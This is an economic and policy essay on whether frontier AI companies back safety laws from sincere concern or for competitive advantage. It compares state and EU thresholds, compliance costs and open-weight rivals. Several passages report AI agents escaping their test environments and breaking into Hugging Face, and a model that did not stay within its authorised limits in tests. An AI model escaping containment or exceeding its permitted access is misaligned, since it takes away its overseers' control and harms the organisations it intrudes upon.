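Companies that sincerely fear their own models can be expected to take costly precautions before a law requires them. Several did so in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, its next flagship model, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also suspended, for two weeks, training meant to prepare its latest models for release. The Associated Press reported another training pause in late September. That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported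 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The companies and their investors bore most of the direct cost, and customers had to wait. OpenAI said its new safeguards took a meaningful amount of computing power and delayed its research, but gave no figure. The cost could be large. If a new model would add a hypothetical $10 billion to a company's annual revenue, each month of delay would postpone more than $800 million in sales, and some customers would go to a competitor instead.

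A company that cared only about profit might also have paused. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or much harsher regulation. The August pause also doesn't seem to have done lasting commercial harm. OpenAI released Astra in early September and told investors that its growth then accelerated, taking annualised revenue to $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of concern, because OpenAI gave up a planned release on the basis of its own tests.

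Companies can take precautions without wanting a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

A company that has already taken precautions might then want a law requiring them. Once OpenAI is paying for monitoring, for example, a law requiring the same monitoring adds little to its costs but makes its competitors pay as well. Its managers might want that law because they fear an accident at a careless competitor or because they resent being the only ones paying, and they could make the same request to legislators in either case.

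OpenAI's longer record is hard to explain by concern about AI's dangers alone. AI models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, yet the company went from proposing licences to opposing government approval of new models. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) describes a wider change among the top AI companies, from begging for regulation to emphasising growth and competition with China. Altman may have sincerely decided that losing to China was the greater danger, but the change also suited a new administration that put American competitiveness first.

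Some of OpenAI's conduct in early 2026 also casts doubt on whether its motives were purely sincere. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 had made those commitments legally binding, but the accusation is not a court finding. By April OpenAI was backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill on liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak on corporate liability and unlikely to pass.

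Anthropic's record fits the explanation better, though it too asked for weaker enforcement in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed giving the government power to stop model releases, including Anthropic's own. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so they have less to gain personally from its success. But together they owned about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the price it sold its shares for, so the fifth they plan to keep would be worth about $30 billion.

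### Federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones

OpenAI proposed this bargain openly in its June blueprint. It offered to accept yearly outside audits and, once CAISI was ready, compulsory federal testing of the most capable models before release. In return, it wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also proposed limits on the testing. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the testing requirement would have a real effect only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

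OpenAI turned to the states because a federal law was hard to get. By May the industry's preferred legislation was failing in Washington. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes Lehane's "reverse federalism" as a backup plan for getting rules the industry could accept, including compulsory audits in Illinois. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI supported the audits.

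OpenAI has been selective about which states it encourages. The Next Web notes that it said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, uses his own money, not the company's, to help fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI rules. The Next Web observes that his donations and OpenAI's support for California's bills are compatible if the aim is to choose which state rules pass.

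OpenAI made a similar choice on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. In September it supported the bill's compulsory audits but did not endorse the bill as a whole, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

A wish for relief from state laws explains OpenAI's June position well, but it doesn't explain why the company asked California for additional duties in August. It also explains little about Anthropic, which opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

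### Damage control after July

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and on 21 August it published its request for a stricter law.

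OpenAI adopted some of its new positions after the break-in, as we would expect if it was mainly trying to repair its reputation, but it already held others before then.

| Subject | OpenAI in June and early July | OpenAI in August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Supported them every year | Still supported them |
| Reports of serious incidents | Wanted them for models already released | Also wanted them when a model in development breaks into another organisation's systems |
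| Monitoring during training | Wanted outside assessors to review companies' internal monitoring from time to time | Wanted a legal duty on developers to monitor |
| State laws | Told states to agree on a common core and avoid "policy creep" | Asked California to go further, and said common rules need not stay frozen |
| Slowing or stopping development | Wanted democratic decisions about the pace of AI, but no CAISI power to block a release | Wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop |

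Damage control explains much of what OpenAI added in August, since the incidents the company wanted developers to report closely resembled what its own agents had just done. That reporting duty would not cover a model that only disabled the monitoring inside its developer's own network, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger internal security. Damage control can't explain the company's support for audits, federal testing or the three state safety laws.

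The company then asked for broader rules. In September Lehane supported federal reporting rules for other serious incidents. He also said developers should have to show that they had effective safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues its objectives in ways its developer did not intend or allow.

A sincerely concerned company might have done the same, because the break-in was new evidence about what its models could do. Lehane cited the jump in capabilities, while NDTV links the change to fears about the break-in. NDTV also reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the California bills it endorsed in September.

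The distinction should become clearer as more time passes after the break-in. In late November, four months after it, Altman and Brockman were still proposing limits on AI development, but no way to enforce them. OpenAI had disclosed further incidents by then, so public attention had little chance to fade.

The timing is clearer for Anthropic, because Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, before the companies disclosed their agents' break-ins. The incidents did not start the change, though they may have made his later proposals more urgent.

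### Share sales and public anger

The companies' plans to sell shares coincided with their June proposals. Anthropic confidentially sent draft listing papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, on 1 June. OpenAI dated its blueprint 2 June, and six days later *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that it had also filed confidentially. A company about to sell shares has good reason to want predictable regulation and to appear trustworthy to regulators.

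The listings make it harder to explain why OpenAI kept asking for regulation after postponing its plans to go public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed by October, and that Altman argued going public would be ill-advised at that point. The postponement may not last long, since The Paypers expects a listing as early as 2027, so OpenAI still has investors to reassure.

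Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised over $81 billion, according to CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). Amodei published his most demanding proposals eleven days later, when Anthropic already had the money. He had also called for slower progress in September, two months before the sale, which was an unlikely way to attract investors to a company whose revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but companies routinely list risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits.

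Public anger is a better explanation for OpenAI's position before July. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, described personal attacks on industry leaders in April. OpenAI also faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in shootings and suicides. In May Lehane said that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they created, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026).

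The pressure continued into the autumn. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. CNBC reported that voters delivered a "stinging rebuke" of AI in the November midterm elections.

Lehane wrote in his September post that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it. If regulation increased that trust, OpenAI could profit even if no competitor were harmed, because more people would buy AI products. This explanation also fits OpenAI's support for protecting children who use chatbots. It fits support for frontier safety laws less closely, because the remedy Lehane proposed in May was to share the industry's wealth, which laws such as SB 53 do not do.

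### Several motives in one company

Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are separate groups, but an AI company can employ both, and one employee can have both the moral and the financial motive. A researcher might join because she fears that AI will escape human control, and be paid partly in shares that will be worth more if competitors fall behind. When she supports a safety law, she may not know how much the shares have influenced her.

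Self-interest can affect which rules a company supports even when its managers are sincere. Suppose they believe that six rules would make AI safer, but they have time to campaign for only two. They might choose the two that the company already follows. Everything they told legislators would be true, but the company would not campaign for the four rules that would change its behaviour. OpenAI's habit of endorsing particular provisions is consistent with this, though it could equally reflect honest doubts about the rest of a bill.

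The most informative cases are rules that would improve safety but reduce a company's lead, such as a government power to block new models. Anthropic has asked for such a power. OpenAI said in June that CAISI should not have it, and has since asked for shared limits without naming anyone to enforce them. This suggests that concern about risk influences Anthropic's policy more than OpenAI's. However, the comparison is based only on proposals, since no American regulator has yet used such a power against either company.

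OpenAI's wish for relief from state laws and the public anger of early 2026 seem to explain most of its June position. The break-in probably explains most of what it added in August. A wish to protect itself from competitors is the least convincing explanation of its support for safety laws, but a better explanation of its requests on chips and government purchasing.

### How long each motive might last

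If OpenAI's support for stricter incident rules came mainly from the break-in, it may weaken after a year or two without another break-in. If it came from public anger, it could last as long as voters remain angry and legislators can credibly threaten harsher rules. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so that threat is unlikely to disappear soon.

Once a federal law displaced the state laws, a company that had wanted relief from them would have less to ask for. It would have a strong reason to defend the federal law but little reason to support making it stricter. A company that supports a restriction for profit will do so only while the restriction is profitable. If a frontier developer lost enough customers to open-weight developers that the restriction didn't cover, it could end up like New York's taxi owners, still paying for a restriction that no longer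 protected it.

Sincere concern depends on who runs the company, not on any of these conditions. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, and his views on licensing changed within two years. Anthropic's founders have more protection from outside shareholders. A company they jointly own holds 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board. Investors who disliked Amodei's proposals would therefore find it hard to replace him, but the same arrangement would protect the founders if they changed their minds.

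Motives can also change after a law passes. If California adopted OpenAI's monitoring requirement soon after the break-in, the company might keep defending the requirement long after it had stopped worrying about its reputation. By then its motive might be that new frontier competitors would have to pay for systems OpenAI had already built.

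## Do AI compliance costs keep rivals out?

AI laws that exempt low-revenue companies from some duties do little to protect OpenAI from a well-funded newcomer. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion, though it had nothing to sell. If it released one of the world's largest models now, American state laws would require it to publish a short report about the model and tell officials about serious safety incidents. It would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or pay an auditor, because those duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue.

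### Who the laws cover

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests as SB 53, one for computing power and one for revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original act identified large developers by computing power, and that the amendments replaced this with California's revenue threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same two thresholds for Illinois.

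The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes this threshold as under review.

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test for basic duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^23 operations, if the model can generate language |
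| Basic duties | A report with each new model, and reports of serious incidents | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content |
| Test for heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in revenue the year before | More than 10^25 operations |
| Heavier duties | A risk framework and summaries of risk assessments, plus yearly independent audits in Illinois | Notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from attack |

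The European thresholds cover many more models than the American one. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 models above 10^25 operations in June 2025, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch count of at least 201 above 10^23. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts only a handful above the American threshold.

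xAI is over both American lines. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so xAI qualifies through its owner, SpaceX, however little it earns from AI. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, would pass the revenue test in the same way if one of its models passed the computing test.

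The French company Mistral was below the revenue threshold for 2025. In February 2026 its chief executive told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Its models were probably also below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. But The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists Mistral among the developers that the European rules affect. A company can therefore have substantial duties in Europe and none under the American frontier laws.

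Companies that build products on other people's models are also outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A start-up could therefore use a little computing power to adapt a huge open-weight model and sell the result without becoming a frontier developer.

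New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large developers to file statements identifying themselves and their main owners, and to share the cost of administering the law. The fee provisions do not specify whether the companies split the cost equally or in proportion to revenue. Suppose administering the law costs a state $8 million a year, and eight companies pay $1 million each. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.002% for one with $50 billion. If the state split the cost in proportion to revenue instead, both would pay the same percentage.

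### What the paperwork costs

Nobody seems to have measured what frontier safety laws cost the companies that follow them. The fiscal committees of state legislatures estimate what a bill will cost the state, but leave out most of what it will cost businesses. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a rough attempt for New York in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* (2025). He used several AI models to estimate the hours of work that the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and were lower for later years. They are AI-generated guesses about the Act before it was amended, but their size is believable, since the first-year figures are roughly equal to the work of one full-time employee, about 2,000 hours a year.

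At an assumed $250 an hour, 2,800 hours of paperwork would cost $700,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. For a company spending $500 million on a model, the paperwork would add 0.14% to that. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the cost of the paperwork would not decide whether the company went ahead.

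New York also reduces paperwork by letting developers publish the required information in a system card, the technical document that many already release with a new model, rather than in a separate report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same provision.

The Illinois audits will cost more. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor that has no financial ties to it and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. Financial audits offer a rough guide to the price. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. At the lower rate, an audit for a company with $500 million in revenue would cost $650,000. AI safety auditors are scarcer than accountants,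 so they may well charge more. The gap between the two rates shows how heavily a compulsory audit could fall on small developers if the law did not exempt them.

The European estimates are better known but concern a different kind of product. In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission considered a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, that cost €170,000 to supply. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, which together is 5% to 9% of that €170,000.

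*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the cost study behind the Commission's assessment, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had misread their numbers. Their highest figure, an extra cost of 17%, was for a company that had none of the required practices in place. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority.

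The two sides disagreed mainly about how many systems the law would cover and how much of the work companies would have done without it. The American frontier laws look cheap for the leading developers on both counts. New York's legislature found, as California's had, that the major developers already published safety frameworks. A challenger without one would have to write it from scratch, which gives the leaders an advantage, but on these figures that advantage is worth perhaps a few million dollars.

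### Delay, security and monitoring

OpenAI has described much larger costs for the controls it tightened in 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they also took "substantial engineering work". But no state had ordered those controls, so they are evidence of what serious precautions cost and little evidence of what it costs to comply with SB 53.

| Cost | How it grows | Whether the three state laws require it |
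|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and reports | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Independent audits | Slowly, as the company gets bigger | In Illinois, from 2028 |
| Monitoring during training | With the computing power used | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
| Secure facilities | In large steps, as the company adds sites | Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but choose the methods |
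| Delay | With the sales postponed and the money spent while waiting | No waiting period, though a company's own framework may lead it to wait |

If California adopted OpenAI's request, monitoring would become a legal duty. The effect on competition would depend on what developers had to pay for. If monitoring uses 2% of the computing power in a training run, that share is the same for large and small developers. But if the software costs $30 million to write, every developer that writes its own faces the same bill, which favours larger ones. A challenger might avoid part of that cost by buying the software from another company, and might rent a secure data centre rather than build one.

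A compulsory delay between models could hurt either challengers or leaders more. Suppose a challenger has $600 million and spends $50 million a month. A three-month wait, about the longest that Amodei has suggested, would use up a quarter of its money while it has no new product to sell. A leader could pay its staff from existing sales during the wait, but it would postpone far more revenue, and it would lose part of its lead if competitors did not have to wait.

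OpenAI seemed to be worried about delay when it opposed further state rules in 2025. It warned Governor Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. Property developers complain about that act mainly because reviews and lawsuits hold up their projects. SB 53, which Newsom signed a month later, requires no official review before a model's release.

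### Where a moat could remain

The revenue threshold puts the cost of the heavier duties on incumbents and spares their small rivals, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the moat argument claims. OpenAI has to comply with these duties, but a laboratory with $400 million in revenue does not.

The laboratory's revenue may not stay at $400 million. Because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that had a qualifying model and first passed $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer in January 2029. In Illinois, the audit duty would begin 90 days later. Thresholds like this can discourage growth. France imposes many extra labour rules on firms once they have 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusual number of French firms stop just below that size.

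An AI company is unlikely to do the same. The paperwork, the audit and the hypothetical $1 million state fee add up to about $2.4 million, or 0.5% of revenue at the threshold. A company in Mistral's position, whose revenue had grown twentyfold in a year, would be foolish to turn customers away to save that amount. The problem would be more serious if crossing the threshold also brought compulsory waiting periods or expensive security requirements.

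Customers could extend compliance costs to companies the laws don't cover. A bank that buys AI services from OpenAI will be able to read the company's Illinois audit, and might then ask a start-up for one too. Something similar has happened with data security. No law requires most American software companies to get a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant checks how a company protects data, but many large customers will not buy from a company without one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, so buyers already have a list of things to ask for. Airia, which sells AI compliance software and would profit if this happened, predicts that the Illinois duties will spread through contracts and procurement. This is plausible, but the audits have not started yet.

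Legislators could also lower the thresholds. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Even a fixed computing threshold covers more companies every year, because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Smaller companies that develop these models would have the basic duties, but the revenue test would still exempt them from the rest.

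So far, most of the pressure has been to cover fewer developers. New York narrowed its definition of a large developer before the law took effect. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the European Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold to relieve their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. A European challenger may therefore face heavier duties because the regulator has not acted, even if no incumbent lobbied for them.

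### What happened under Europe's data protection law

No one has yet studied how frontier AI laws affect competition. The closest well-measured parallel is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies of almost every size, so it shows roughly what can happen when small firms get no exemption.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small vendors. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share relative to the rest.

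Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Four companies with 25% each score 2,500. If one of them grows to 40% and the others shrink to 20%, the score rises 12% to 2,800. A 17% rise in a few weeks is therefore large.

The effect did not last in the market as a whole. By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per website and market concentration had both returned to about where they started. The effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped vendors out of caution and taken them back when few penalties followed. The study compares shares of website use, so it does not show whether Google made more money under the GDPR than it would have without it. Google and Facebook did gain share from the law, although American technology companies had lobbied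 hard to weaken it.

The websites worried about their own liability, so they chose suppliers they thought were safe. A hospital choosing an AI model could reason the same way, even if the law placed no duties on smaller suppliers.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. Most of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps matter more, because nobody can predict which ones will become popular. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to create them, the paper estimates that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third.

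That last figure depends heavily on the model. Even the estimates of exit and entry rely mainly on timing. Apps from anywhere in the world can reach European users, so there was no comparable group of apps that the law didn't affect. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store during this period, which makes the timing harder to interpret.

Many of those apps earned almost nothing, so a few days of legal work could be enough to make developers abandon them. A company preparing to spend $500 million on a model will not give up over $2 million in compliance costs. The GDPR studies are therefore a poor guide to competition among frontier developers, but a better guide to what might happen if legislators extended the same duties to thousands of small AI companies.

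### Rivals outside the rules

Even a costly rule gives large developers little protection if customers can switch to a competitor that does not follow it. The most likely such competitors are developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The state laws do not exempt foreign companies. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois.

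But a foreign developer is covered only if it exceeds the thresholds. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked in October 2026 as the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. The company's Hong Kong prospectus showed 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, or about $43 million. That revenue could have grown tenfold in 2025 without reaching $500 million.

The computing threshold misses important models too. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek's R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. By this rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the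 European one. R1 still became a serious competitor to American models.

Even if the law covered a Chinese developer and the developer ignored it, American customers could still use its model. A cloud company in the United States can download the weights and sell access to them, and under the New York law, merely hosting a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer. California's attorney general might sue the Chinese developer, but would have trouble collecting a penalty from a firm with no American assets.

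The European rules have a better chance of reaching such companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and the Commission has not said which companies received them.

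How much protection this leaves the American leaders depends partly on how far behind the open-weight models are.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, on average | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models and leading closed American ones | Just over 4 months |
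| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the table does not show that the gap has grown. They all depend on benchmarks, and a developer can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally useful at work. A six-month lead also matters more to some customers than to others. A bank defending itself against hackers may want the best model available, while a shop that needs product descriptions can save money by using an older one.

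The leaders still receive most of the money. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how many people use Chinese models, since anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer.

Salop and Scheffman's model shows how much these competitors matter. In the earlier example, the price rose by $5 and the dominant firm, which paid $3 a unit to comply, gained $2 a unit. If half of the rivals' output came from companies the rule didn't cover, and those companies responded to prices in the same way as the others, the price would rise by only $2.50 and the dominant firm would lose 50 cents a unit. If even more of the competition came from such companies, the rule would act mainly as a tax on the companies that obeyed it.

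This could push a leading developer to turn against the rule, or to ask governments to extend it to open-weight models, just as the railways sought regulation of trucks. OpenAI has so far rejected asking for such an extension, though the policies it has requested on chip exports and government purchasing would still affect Chinese competitors.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who was about to join the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that frontier rules should apply to large AI companies as a whole, as many financial rules apply to banks. They think legislators have put too much weight on the size of a particular training run.

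They accept that the law often has to use rough proxies, but think computing power is becoming a bad one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that answers better when it has more time to reason, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047. The computing power used to train a model is a worse guide to its abilities if much of the improvement comes from computing done while the model is answering questions.

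Computing power is also hard to count. A company might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing power used in these cases, and different states could decide differently. If models someday keep learning while people use them, the boundary between training and use could disappear. Companies would have a reason to keep each model just under the threshold, and regulators would have to inspect training records to detect this.

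Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, applying rules to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would then extend to dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a stolen research secret, a disloyal employee, or many small models working together. They leave open how strict those duties should be, describing options that range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations receive.

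A high spending threshold would spare small companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage because it reduces the pressure towards market concentration. It would also cover some different companies than SB 53 does. A laboratory with no sales would qualify if it spent enough, while a company with $600 million in revenue and a modest research budget would not. Spending seems a better way than revenue to identify who is at the frontier. The threshold would give the largest developers no fixed-cost advantage over small rivals, so they would need another motive to support the law.

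Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a company could escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. They are more worried that the threshold would cover too little. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, rules for a few rich companies would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between countries. They would put much of the effort into protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

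## Are the open-source critics right to call it capture?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Supporters of open-weight models had been making similar charges since 2023.

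The charge of capture combines three arguments. The motive argument is that the companies warning about AI would profit from the rules they ask for. The cost argument is that small developers can't afford to comply with those rules. The structural argument is that a developer can't monitor, recall or shut down a model once others have downloaded its weights, so a law requiring any of these would in effect ban open release. People often treat evidence for one of these arguments as evidence for all of them.

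### Who profits from the warnings

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, gave the motive argument its best-known form in a June 2023 essay on why people were panicking about AI. Andreessen (2023) borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and identified the bootleggers as executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, as a precedent. Reformers had wanted to deal with banks that were too big to fail, he argued, and the same banks came out of it much bigger.

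That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture the regulation of their own industry. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

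A company's motive is a reason to check its warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. Smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of fire, and fire is still dangerous. The argument from motive is also less persuasive because some people with nothing to sell are worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely. Yoshua Bengio, who is also worried, has spent his career mostly in universities.

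The critics have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm does better if start-ups face fewer rules, Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies, and Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when LeCun worked there. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject the claims of both sides.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied his own theory to AI more carefully than Andreessen did, because he considered the rule's effects without judging anyone's sincerity. He wrote that Altman's 2023 call for licences might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that OpenAI could still gain an advantage as the first company in a market sheltered by the government.

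Much of the evidence about sincerity is gossip. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). After years of covering companies, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking their concern. That is one reporter's impression, but it is probably a better guide than an anonymous anecdote.

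Anthropic's reply to Sacks is more useful where outsiders can check it. A week after the accusation, Amodei pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The earlier calculations showed that such an exemption removes most of what a large company could gain from its small rivals' compliance costs.

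Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is a good argument about start-ups that build on Claude, such as one making a legal research tool, but a weak one about start-ups that train competing models, because they take customers away from Anthropic.

### Whether small developers can pay

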